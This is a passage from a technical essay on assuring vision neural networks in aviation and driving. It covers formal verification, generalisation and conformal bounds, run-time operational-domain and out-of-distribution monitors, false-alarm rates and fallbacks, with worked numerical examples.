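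Defenders of formal verification reply that a conditional proof is still useful. Katz and colleagues point out that an earlier certification method used 1.5 million simulated encounters and still could not rule out faults in the encounters that fell between them. Failed proofs are useful too. The counterexample in the table above confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that simulations had already shown, and engineers can use Teuber and colleagues' unsafe regions for retraining or to decide when a backup controller should take over. This reply is convincing for collision avoidance, where software can check most of the condition on which the proof depends.

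### Why X shrinks for images

No one can write limits on pixel values that include every picture of a stop sign and exclude everything else. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, addresses this problem. The standard defines a domain as the set of a network's possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. These attributes must be clearly defined, and a robustness specification should set bounds on them.

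This definition combines inputs with conditions in the world, which the previous sections treated separately. In one of the standard's examples, a face must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and be more than 70% visible. A person can apply that rule to a photograph, but a verifier cannot translate "70% visible" into limits on pixel values without a model of faces.

The standard also distinguishes global robustness, which applies to all possible inputs, from local robustness, which applies around one sample. It cites air traffic collision avoidance as a case where people can specify global properties, because each input has a meaning. For images, verification is usually local. A verifier might try to prove that a network still recognises the car in one photograph after rotations of up to 5 degrees. The standard notes that such a guarantee does not extend to other samples.

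The most common choice of X, the set of inputs a proof covers, is one photograph and every image whose values each differ from it by at most ε. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and an ε of one brightness level, X contains up to 3^3,072 images, or about 10^1,466. These are too many to test, and they all look the same to a person. They make up only about one in 10^5,900 of the images with the right format. Proofs for 10,000 photographs would cover 10,000 such neighbourhoods, but none of the images between them.

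### Verification of perception networks in 2026

An annual competition compares the tools for this work. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its latest problems. Several involve perception:

- In a test of vision transformers, each value of a 32 by 32 image can change by one brightness level. The networks have only two or three layers and label about 60% of unaltered images correctly.
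- A simplified object detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tools have to show that at least one box still finds the same object after small changes, which does not exclude extra boxes around things that aren't there.
- For an indoor robot, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.
- An image classifier with 138 million parameters takes 224 by 224 images. The changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 values.

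The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how much of the input range the proof must cover, as well as on the network's size. According to Teuber and colleagues, local methods sometimes scale to hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, while the largest networks they had verified over a full input range had 270.

Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this makes the networks somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks of the same design, which sort small photographs into ten classes. The network trained for changes of up to 2 brightness levels labelled 83.5% of the unaltered test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct label under such changes. For the network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

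The proofs also assume that the verifier is free of errors. The competition's winning tool solved 3,164 problems, and the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool solved 2,637 and had 94 such results. The organisers eventually want the tools to produce proofs that others can check.

Changes in brightness describe a moving camera poorly, because a slight turn shifts the whole picture. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for flat surfaces such as road signs and runways. Geometry determines how each pixel changes as the camera moves. The method computes upper and lower bounds on these changes and passes them to a verifier.

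One test of the method used a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. The verifier could certify only 16% of the test images for shifts of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The network may still be correct on an uncertified image, because the bounds also include images that no camera would produce, and a check can run out of time. The developers also had not trained this network for robustness. On networks that recognise traffic signs, the verifier certified no image for any of the six camera movements tested, which went up to 5 degrees or 1 metre.

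Even a perfect score for 10 cm shifts would cover little of a landing. Dario and colleagues' runway images span about 5.4 km along the approach, so covering that distance in 10 cm steps would take about 54,000 starting photographs. Changes in height, angle, weather and runway would multiply that number. *LARD 2.0* (2026) mentions similar robustness proofs by Kouvaros and colleagues for networks that find key points on a runway to estimate an aircraft's position.

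One way to enlarge X is to put a second network, which generates the images, in front of the first. Ladner and colleagues describe such a benchmark for an aircraft steering along a taxiway. The combined network takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, plus two variables that represent changes in the surroundings. X is then a four-dimensional box again, and one proof can cover a whole range of positions. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. To apply it to a real camera, engineers would need evidence that the real frames are among those images. A frame with a puddle or a shadow might not be, if the generator never learned to produce one.

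Defenders of local proofs can fairly say that they are the strongest available evidence that a network withstands small disturbances such as sensor noise, and that failed proofs reveal weaknesses before anyone flies with the network. But a local proof covers a new frame in operation only if that frame lies within ε of an already verified photograph. This condition is almost never met, because a frame from a moving camera will usually differ from every verified photograph by more than one brightness level.

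### Dividing all images into classes

Work on railways starts from the whole input format instead. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) study a network that looks for obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. They partition the image input space into equivalence classes by analysing the network's layers mathematically. They then use these classes in statistical tests to estimate the probability of a remaining error, with an upper confidence limit.

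A partition puts every image in some class, so testing each class means every image is represented. Peleska and colleagues argue that using the network's internal structure is essential for showing that the tests have covered it. But inputs in the same class can have different correct answers. If a network treats a painted tunnel entrance like a real one, both could end up in the same class, and testers who sampled only real tunnels would miss the error.

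The method still assumes that engineers know how often each class of input occurs on the line, because they have to weight the classes by frequency to combine the separate results into one error rate. They take these frequencies from recorded journeys, but the frequencies may change in winter or on another route.

### Bounds that assume the same distribution

Assuring a network often amounts to testing it on held-out data, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) observes about aviation. Generalisation bounds add a mathematical guarantee on how far the true error rate can exceed the measured one. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA's objectives call for quantifiable bounds of this kind.

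A simple bound follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples and M is the number of models that training could have produced. If the developers measure the error on data they did not use to train or choose the model, M is 1 and ln M is 0.

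Suppose a detector is wrong on 0.3% of 10,000 held-out frames. With δ = 0.05, the added term is √(2.996/20,000), or 1.2%, so with 95% confidence the true error rate is at most 1.5%.

The bound is much weaker if the developers know only the error on the training data. A network of the size used for ACAS Xu has 13,305 parameters. If each is stored in 32 bits, M is 2^425,760, and even with a million training examples the added term is 38 percentage points. For a network with a million parameters, the term exceeds 300 points, which makes the bound useless. Researchers have found tighter bounds for large networks, but the standard ones rely on the same assumption about the data.

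The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. In the earlier example of two cities, the detector's error rate was 0.3% where murals were rare and 2.1% where they were common. A developer who tested in the first city would have a correct bound of 1.5% there, but the detector would exceed it in the second city. This would not contradict the theorem, because its assumption would not hold in the second city.

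The bound is still useful because it accounts for the chance that the model did well on the test set by luck. It also shows that reducing the added term to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million frames. But no theorem can provide evidence that the condition holds. Developers can compare unlabelled frames from the two cities, and a clear difference is a good reason for caution. If they find none, there may still be a difference that is too rare or subtle for their comparison to detect. The most direct evidence is a labelled sample from the second city, which gives a new bound for that city, but someone has to collect the data there first.

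### Ben-David's bound for a changed distribution

There are also bounds for the case where the distribution changes. The best known comes from Ben-David and colleagues' *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a model h that chooses between two labels, it states that

error in operation(h) ≤ error in training conditions(h) + ½d + λ

The term ½d measures how much the inputs have changed between training and operation. Any two models of the type in question disagree at some rate in training conditions and at some rate in operation, and ½d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models. The calculation doesn't use correct answers, so developers can estimate ½d from unlabelled data, although finding the pair with the largest difference is hard.

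The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates across the two settings that a single model of this type can achieve. It depends on the right answers in each setting, and a small λ means that one model could do well in both.

Suppose that some pair of models disagrees on exactly the frames with murals. These are 1% of the first city's images and 10% of the second's, so ½d is at least 9 percentage points. The bound on the second city's error rate is then at least 0.3% + 9% + λ, which is 9.3% even if λ is zero, while the true error rate is 2.1%. The bound is correct but loose because it depends on the pair of models whose disagreement rate differs most between the two cities. For large networks that can tell almost any two datasets apart, ½d can approach 100%.

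λ is the more serious problem, because calculating it requires labels from operation. For example, a model might see only a close-up of a yellow line on a road and have to decide whether it separates opposing traffic. In the United States it usually does, but in Germany yellow lines usually mark temporary lanes at roadworks. The close-ups may look the same in both countries, so ½d could be close to zero. If the right answer for every picture differed between the two countries, any single model would be wrong about each picture in one country or the other. λ would then be 100%, and no one could tell from the unlabelled pictures.

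Developers who have labels from operation can measure the error there directly, so they need the bound less. Without these labels, they have to argue that λ is small. That argument is reasonable when the meaning of the labels is stable; for example, a pedestrian in snow is still a pedestrian. It rests on knowledge of the task, and assessors can at least see and question it.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

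Conformal prediction, which Christensen and colleagues used to set the threshold of their kernel-based ODD, can also put a margin around a model's outputs. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead. Its developers take 99 frames they did not use in training, each with a known distance, calculate the size of the error on each, and sort the errors. If the 90th smallest is 2.4 m, they report every new estimate with a margin of 2.4 m on either side, so an estimate of 30 m becomes a range from 27.6 to 32.4 m.

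The range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 90% if the new frame is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 frames is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and in 90 of these cases it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. In general, with n old frames and a permitted miss rate α, the developers use the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

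The method requires no assumption about the model. A bad model gets wide ranges, but they contain the right answer just as often. This makes the method especially useful for networks that nobody can analyse.

However, the 90% is an average over all frames. In the earlier weather example, 10% of operation took place in rain. The guarantee would still hold if the range contained the true distance on every dry frame and missed it on every rainy one. Developers can calibrate separately for rain if they have enough labelled rainy frames and a reliable way to recognise rain.

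Exchangeability is somewhat weaker than the assumption behind the generalisation bound, since the frames do not have to be independent, but it still excludes most of the ways operation differs from development. If a camera gets dirtier over the months, the newest frame is more likely to have a large error, so its rank is no longer random. Frames from one drive are also not exchangeable with a frame from the next, because frames from the same drive resemble each other. To defend the assumption, developers would need to calibrate on whole drives, chosen in the same way as the future ones, and show that nothing relevant has changed since.

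### When the data are not exchangeable

Without exchangeability, the ordinary method gives no guarantee, as *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) notes. Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, worked out how much can be lost. Their method lets developers give each calibration record a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, so that records more like the new input count for more. The probability of containing the right answer is then at least

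1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of record i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The quantity dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors would change if record i and the new case swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, the swap leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so every dᵢ is zero.

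Suppose 50 of the 99 frames date from last summer, with dᵢ = 20%, and 49 are recent, with dᵢ = 2%. With equal weights, the loss is at most (50 × 20% + 49 × 2%)/100, or 11 percentage points, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 79%. If the developers give the old frames no weight, the loss is at most 49 × 2%/50, or 2 points, and the guarantee is 88%, but the margin then depends on only 49 frames.

The distances dᵢ depend on the model's errors, not on the raw images, so new billboards in a city don't weaken the guarantee if the errors stay the same. But developers cannot calculate the errors in operation without the correct answers, so they have to estimate or assume the dᵢ, much as they would λ.

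A large loss occurred recently with the kernel-based ODD of Christensen and colleagues, which rejected 41% of acceptable conditions in their test when it should have rejected at most 10%. Barber and colleagues' bound implies that the average distance was at least about 31 percentage points, but no one could have calculated that from the calibration records alone.

A different remedy adjusts the margin during operation. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès widen the range a little after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. If the target is 10% misses, the share of misses over T predictions then differs from the target by at most about 0.9/(γT) for any sequence of inputs, where γ is the size of the adjustment. With γ = 0.005 and 10,000 predictions, the difference is at most about 1.8 percentage points.

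This guarantee needs no assumption about the inputs, but the system must learn the right answer after each prediction. A car could do this for distance estimates if a laser sensor measured the same gap a moment later. A pedestrian detector usually gets no such correction, and if it missed someone, the correction would come too late for that person. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so hundreds of misses could occur in a single snowstorm.

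## Detecting at run time that an input lies outside

When nobody can show in advance that every input will meet a guarantee's assumptions, the system can still check inputs as they arrive. EASA expects developers to monitor the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation, according to the summary of its guidance in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*.

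### Three different checks

A runtime monitor can check any of three things:

- whether the operating conditions are inside the ODD;
- whether the input resembles the training data;
- whether the model's output is likely to be wrong.

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues distinguished three kinds of run-time monitor. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the operating conditions, usually with separate sensors. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares the input with the training data, without using the model. An error detector, which they call an out-of-model-scope monitor, checks the model's internal values or output for signs of failure. Researchers have often used "out-of-distribution detection" for both of the last two.

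Many published OOD detectors read values from inside the model, so Dario and colleagues count them as error detectors. This matters when engineers investigate an alarm, because an unusual internal value can mean either that the input was strange or that the model misread an ordinary one.

The three checks can give conflicting results. Suppose a detector's ODD is dry city streets by day, and its developers also trained it on some rainy streets to make it more robust:

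| Inside the ODD | Like the training data | Output right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | The detector misses a child behind a parked car, although the training set has many such scenes |
| yes | no | yes | It finds a person in a carnival costume unlike anything in the training set |
| yes | no | no | It puts a box around a life-size cardboard figure outside a cinema |
| no | yes | yes | It finds everyone on a rainy street |
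| no | yes | no | On the same street, it misses a person under an umbrella |
| no | no | yes | It finds the only person on a snowy street, although it never trained on snow |

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector for European cars to show where such problems come from. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign may be inside the domain but appear in too few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose poor training settings. More data would help with the rare sign, but would not necessarily fix a failure caused by poor settings.

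### How an ODD monitor works

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor measures each condition during operation, compares it with the range in the ODD and raises an alarm if any measurement is outside its range. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) specifies such conditions for a car that parks itself, with light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, fog as visibility in metres and speed in kilometres per hour.

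Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify monitors made of fixed rules. But these monitors still depend on their sensors and on someone having listed the right conditions.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested an ODD monitor in flight. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. A six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera stood in for the air taxi, and mannequins stood in for the people. A small neural network looked for people in the images, and four sub-monitors checked the conditions:

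| Sub-monitor | Permitted range | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 20 to 50 m above ground | subtracted the terrain height on a map from the satellite-based altitude |
| Speed | up to 10 m/s | read the flight controller's velocity |
| Camera angle | within 10° of vertical | read the drone's attitude |
| Position | inside the geofence for the current part of the mission | compared the position with four overlapping areas |

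A separate OOD detector examined the images. The system treated a detection as trustworthy only if neither monitor raised an alarm.

The team made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. Six of the flights broke an ODD limit on purpose, for example by flying at 80 m or 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted by 45°. The researchers then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects:

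| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were right | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins found | 51% | 87% |

The limits, which came from the available training data and the engineers' judgement, did separate good conditions from bad ones. But half the flights left the ODD deliberately, so an air taxi that rarely leaves its ODD would benefit much less from the monitor than these figures suggest. The detector also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, where an ODD monitor isn't designed to raise an alarm. The monitors didn't control the drone, and Torens and colleagues calculated the improvement afterwards by leaving out images from outside the ODD.

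### How an OOD detector scores an image

For the last flight, the DLR team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with its camera vertical, so checks on altitude, speed and angle could not reveal the tape. Torens and colleagues could detect it from the share of each image that consists of edges, which was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) hardly differed.

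An OOD detector can combine several such measurements. The developers compute them for every training image and record their averages μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each one varies and how they vary together. For a new image with measurements v, the Mahalanobis distance is

d(v) = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

The detector raises an alarm if the distance d exceeds a cut-off. Suppose brighter images usually contain more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image one standard deviation above average on both measurements has a distance of 1.05. An image one standard deviation above average in brightness and one below in edges has a distance of 3.16, although neither measurement is unusual. A detector that checks each measurement separately, such as Dario and colleagues', would accept both images.

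The distance d is closely related to the leverage used in chemistry. For the same n training examples, leverage equals 1/n + d²/(n − 1). Neither accounts for whether the model is right.

Developers can set the cut-off from held-out familiar images, as Christensen and colleagues did for their kernel-based ODD. If 95% of these images score below it, about 5% of familiar images will cause false alarms.

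Many detectors for images compute a score from the internal values of a trained classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. One such score, the Mahalanobis score, barely separated dogs from familiar images (0.537, against 0.5 for chance). Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal values for the two were similar.

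The method also failed as an error detector, because the network had no label for dogs and misclassified every one. Li and colleagues argue that larger models or better scores cannot fix detectors of this kind, because a classifier learns only what helps it choose among its own labels.

### Looking for errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should aim to catch wrong outputs, whether or not the input is familiar. One reason is that nobody can say exactly which inputs count as familiar. When they doubled the brightness of some small photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs as out-of-distribution would reject about four right answers for every wrong one.

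They also tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They combined three image datasets with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network, and simulated the detector by labelling each image as familiar or unfamiliar according to its known origin. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse on altered and adversarial images.

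In operation, a perfect OOD detector could miss a far higher share of the model's errors. Suppose 1% of frames are unfamiliar, and the model gets half of those wrong, along with 1% of the familiar ones. It then makes errors on unfamiliar frames in 0.5% of all frames and on familiar frames in 0.99%. The detector would flag only the unfamiliar frames, so it would miss about two thirds of the errors.

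One simple error detector, a box monitor, uses the values a network computes just before its final output. Developers collect these values for training examples the network got right, sort the examples into clusters, and record the lowest and highest of each value within each cluster. These ranges form a box for each cluster, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new input's values fit in none of the boxes. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out the training examples the network got wrong raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% on average, with hardly any change in the share of alarms that were correct.

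In an object detector, such a monitor examines the values behind each detection. If the model misses a person and returns nothing, there may be no values to examine. For a landing approach, developers can add a rule that exactly one runway must be visible. No similar rule exists for pedestrians on a street, because often there are none.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* breaks down the internal values of a model that locates runway corners into 512 recurring patterns. It separates patterns that occur across all four image sources, such as runway edges, from those tied to the look of one source. A simple classifier then uses 34 of the patterns to detect whether the model has found enough of a runway for its output to be trusted. The classifier scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the dataset was artificial, so its performance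 on real failures is unknown.

### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on their runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The OOD detector checked brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and the error detector was a box monitor. An output counted as wrong if it missed the runway or contained a false detection. The first three columns of figures are shares of all the images, and the last follows from them:

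| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD monitor | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error detector | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but largely because they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors. Outputs that passed all three monitors were still wrong 17.7% of the time, only slightly less often than unchecked outputs.

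About 38% of the error detector's rejections were real errors, compared with 22% for each of the other two monitors. The detector being monitored apparently worked almost as well outside the permitted approach path as inside it, so the ODD monitor mostly removed correct outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

They then added noise, blur, fog and other disturbances to the images. These changes didn't affect the position data, so the ODD monitor could not detect them:

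| Disturbance | Wrong outputs | Caught by OOD detector | Caught by error detector | Right outputs rejected by OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 3.9% | 67.9% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 18.4% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 8.0% | 66.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% |

The OOD detector caught every error under mild noise, but only by rejecting nearly every image. Under medium frosted blur it rejected 19% of images, the same share as on the undisturbed set, so the blur seems to have barely changed its four measurements.

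Severe noise made both the model and the error detector perform worse. The detector caught 20% of the model's errors on undisturbed images but only 6% under severe noise. Dario and colleagues explain that the detector relies on the model's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. They therefore recommend removing clearly abnormal images first and using the detector on the rest.

### What OOD detection can learn

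An OOD detector normally learns from familiar inputs only, because nobody can collect examples of everything else. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any training method could work in general. They call the task learnable if, as the training set grows, a single method's error approaches the lowest achievable error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. The unfamiliar inputs belong to classes missing from the training data.

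No training method can learn to accept and reject inputs correctly for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. One obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar frames and 50% of unfamiliar ones are so blurred that nobody can tell them apart. If 1% of frames in operation are unfamiliar, 9.9% of all frames will be blurred and familiar and 0.5% blurred and unfamiliar, so the detector should accept blurred frames. If half of all frames are unfamiliar, those figures become 5% and 25%, and the detector should reject them. The training data are identical in both cases, so no training method can make the right choice in both.

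Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that the task remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- the family of possible detectors has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), as networks of a fixed size normally do;
- there is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in the family can accept;
- for every input, some detector in the family would reject it.

Photographs of red and blue cars, for example, don't settle whether a green car is familiar. Both answers fit the data.

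The task becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, for example when the distributions do not overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the neural network is large enough. Digital images technically meet the finiteness condition. A detector could accept only exact copies of its training images, but it would need a training set on the scale of the 10^362,000 possible small images.

A guaranteed gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is more useful. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies further than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and will accept more of the familiar ones as the training data grow. The kernel-based ODD described earlier uses distance to known records in a similar way.

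Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that such a gap is sufficient. Without one, a lack of overlap between the distributions is not enough, even with no fixed limit on how much data the method collects before stopping. They also show that non-overlapping distributions become learnable if the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs is smooth enough. They suggest that detectors may work well on standard tests because the test data have properties like these.

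Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is feasible when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style, and may be impossible when they are similar. Their *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the impossibility results to a measure that depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so choosing a better cut-off does not avoid the problem.

These theorems mean that a detector's developer has to assume something about inputs nobody has collected, such as a minimum distance from the training data. A photograph of a cow on a runway may satisfy that assumption, but a photograph of a person on an electric scooter probably does not, because the person looks too much like a pedestrian. The theorems do not show that any particular detector is bad.

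### A detector with an undefined domain

Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their comparison because such a detector is itself a trained model with no stated domain, and any further detector trained to check it would have the same problem.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that it is easier to get evidence about a learned detector's false alarms than about its missed detections. Developers have plenty of familiar inputs and can measure how often these cause alarms. They can also compare two detectors on a chosen set of unfamiliar inputs. But they have no representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs, so they cannot justify an estimate of the share a detector will catch.

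A check that doesn't involve learning can end the regress. The same work gives the example of a component intended for use in Germany. Suppose half of all uses outside its scope happen because the vehicle has left the country, and a position check detects this 99% of the time. The check then catches 0.5 × 99% = 49.5% of out-of-scope uses, even if the system detects none of the others. The positioning receiver can also fail, but engineers can test it at known locations. The assumption that half of these uses happen abroad is harder to defend, because it requires knowing how often the component leaves its scope for other reasons.

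Simple rules are also readable. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees to refine their parking system's limits from simulations. One resulting rule places a car travelling at 60 km/h outside the ODD, but another places the same car inside it if there is no rain. A reader can find this contradiction by comparing the two rules, whereas a similar fault in a neural network would be spread over thousands of weights.

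A different kind of sensor can also limit the regress, provided it fails for different reasons. If a camera-based detector misses 1% of people, a radar misses 2%, and the failures are independent, both miss the same person 0.02% of the time. But if heavy spray hides 0.5% of people from both, the combined rate is at least 0.5%, which is at least 25 times as high. Several networks trained on the same images offer less protection, because they can all make the same mistake without disagreeing.

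These checks work for conditions that engineers can name and measure, such as a border, a blurred lens or a radar echo with no matching detection. They don't help much with a cardboard figure that reflects radar, or with a pedestrian whom both sensors miss on an ordinary day. For those cases, engineers still depend on learned detectors whose detection rates they cannot fully justify.

### 1,800 false alarms an hour

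A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Reducing this to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003%.

Most alarms would be false even if the monitor caught nearly every input outside the domain. If a monitor checks 10 frames a second, one frame in 10,000 is outside, and the monitor catches 95% of those but also rejects 5% of good frames, it raises about 3.4 justified alarms and 1,800 false ones an hour. Only about one alarm in 530 is then real. Adding monitors makes this worse if any one of them can reject a frame, because three independent monitors with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would together reject 14% of good frames.

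Developers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. Requiring three would delay the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about 4.5 times an hour. But consecutive frames look alike, so a shadow that triggers one alarm will often trigger the next few. If false alarms come in runs of 30 frames, the 1,800 alarms form 60 episodes of three seconds each, and the three-frame rule removes none of them.

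False alarms also affect the people who have to respond to them. In Torens and colleagues' design, a warning light comes on when the system filters out an image, and a counter shows the pilot how many it has filtered out in the last 30 seconds. At 10 frames a second and a 5% false-alarm rate, the counter would show about 15 when nothing was wrong, so a pilot could reasonably learn to ignore it.

### What the system does after an alarm

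According to Hodge and colleagues, developers should decide in advance what the system does immediately after an alarm, how to assess the alarm's impact, and how to correct the cause. The first step is usually to stop using the model's output. A system that uses the model to detect people then has to treat the scene as unknown, because if it treated a discarded output like an empty one, it would act as if nobody were there.

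A common design in aviation, set out in the standard ASTM F3269, pairs a complex function with a simpler recovery function. A monitor watches the complex function, and a switch transfers control to the recovery function if necessary. Torens and colleagues point out that the standard leaves the thresholds and the timing of the switch to the developer.

The developer also has to decide when the model may take over again. If the system switches back as soon as an alarm ends, it may alternate rapidly between the model and the fallback. Waiting for 30 seconds without an alarm would prevent this, but at 10 frames a second and a 5% false-alarm rate, the system would in effect never switch back. If the alarms were independent, only about one 30-second period in five million would be free of them.

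An ODD monitor can give an early warning if a condition changes gradually. With an altitude limit of 50 m and a warning at 45 m, the pilot of an aircraft climbing at 2 m/s has two and a half seconds to react. Image-based monitors often can't give an early warning, because glare can make a frame unusable within a tenth of a second.

The hardest part of handling an input outside the domain is finding a safe fallback. Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. The fallback therefore usually does less than the model, for example by stopping, waiting or asking a person for help.

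In the DLR scenario, the air taxi can hover and check again, fly to another landing site or hand control to a pilot. Torens and colleagues warn that these options can run out. Hovering uses up the battery, a dirty lens will cause the same alarm at the next site, and a pilot who relies on that camera will see the same blurred picture. Torens and colleagues also warn that an attacker could exploit false detections to block landings, perhaps at several sites at once.

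Road vehicles have more options than aircraft, but stopping is not always safe for them. A slow shuttle can usually stop on a quiet street, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a freeway creates a new hazard. An air taxi on final approach can't stop, so it needs enough energy to climb away and another landing site where the cause of the alarm will not prevent landing.

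## What a safety case can claim when the domain is uncertain

A fallback such as stopping or climbing away helps only after an alarm. A safety case also has to cover unfamiliar inputs that raise no alarm, and errors on ordinary inputs. The simplest way to combine these cases is to add up the expected errors.

### Errors inside and outside the domain

Suppose engineers have assumed a domain for a model, such as its ODD or a region around its training data. Every input in operation then lies either inside or outside it, so the probability of an uncaught wrong output is

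P = (1 − q) · e + q · (1 − d) · m

Here q is the share of inputs that fall outside the domain, and d is the share of those that a monitor detects. The model's error rate is e on inputs inside the domain and m on outside inputs that the monitor misses.

As an example, let 1% of inputs lie outside. The monitor detects 95% of them, and the model is wrong on half of the rest. Inside the domain, it is wrong on 0.01%. Then

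P = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00035

That is about 3.5 errors in 10,000 inputs, and 72% of them come from the 1% of inputs outside the domain. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Errors per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| No errors at all inside the domain | 2.5 |
| 2% of inputs outside instead of 1% | 6.0 |
| Wrong on every missed input instead of half | 6.0 |
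| 80% detected instead of 95% | 11.0 |

Making the model perfect inside the domain would remove less than a third of the errors, while a drop in detection from 95% to 80% would triple them.

The formula assumes that the system responds safely to every alarm. Suppose the fallback fails 1% of the time and the monitor also rejects 5% of the inputs inside the domain. Alarms on inputs outside the domain then add about one failure per 10,000 inputs, and false alarms add about five, bringing the total to 9.3. False alarms become the largest source of failures, although the model would have handled nearly all the inputs that triggered them correctly.

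### What tests inside the domain leave out

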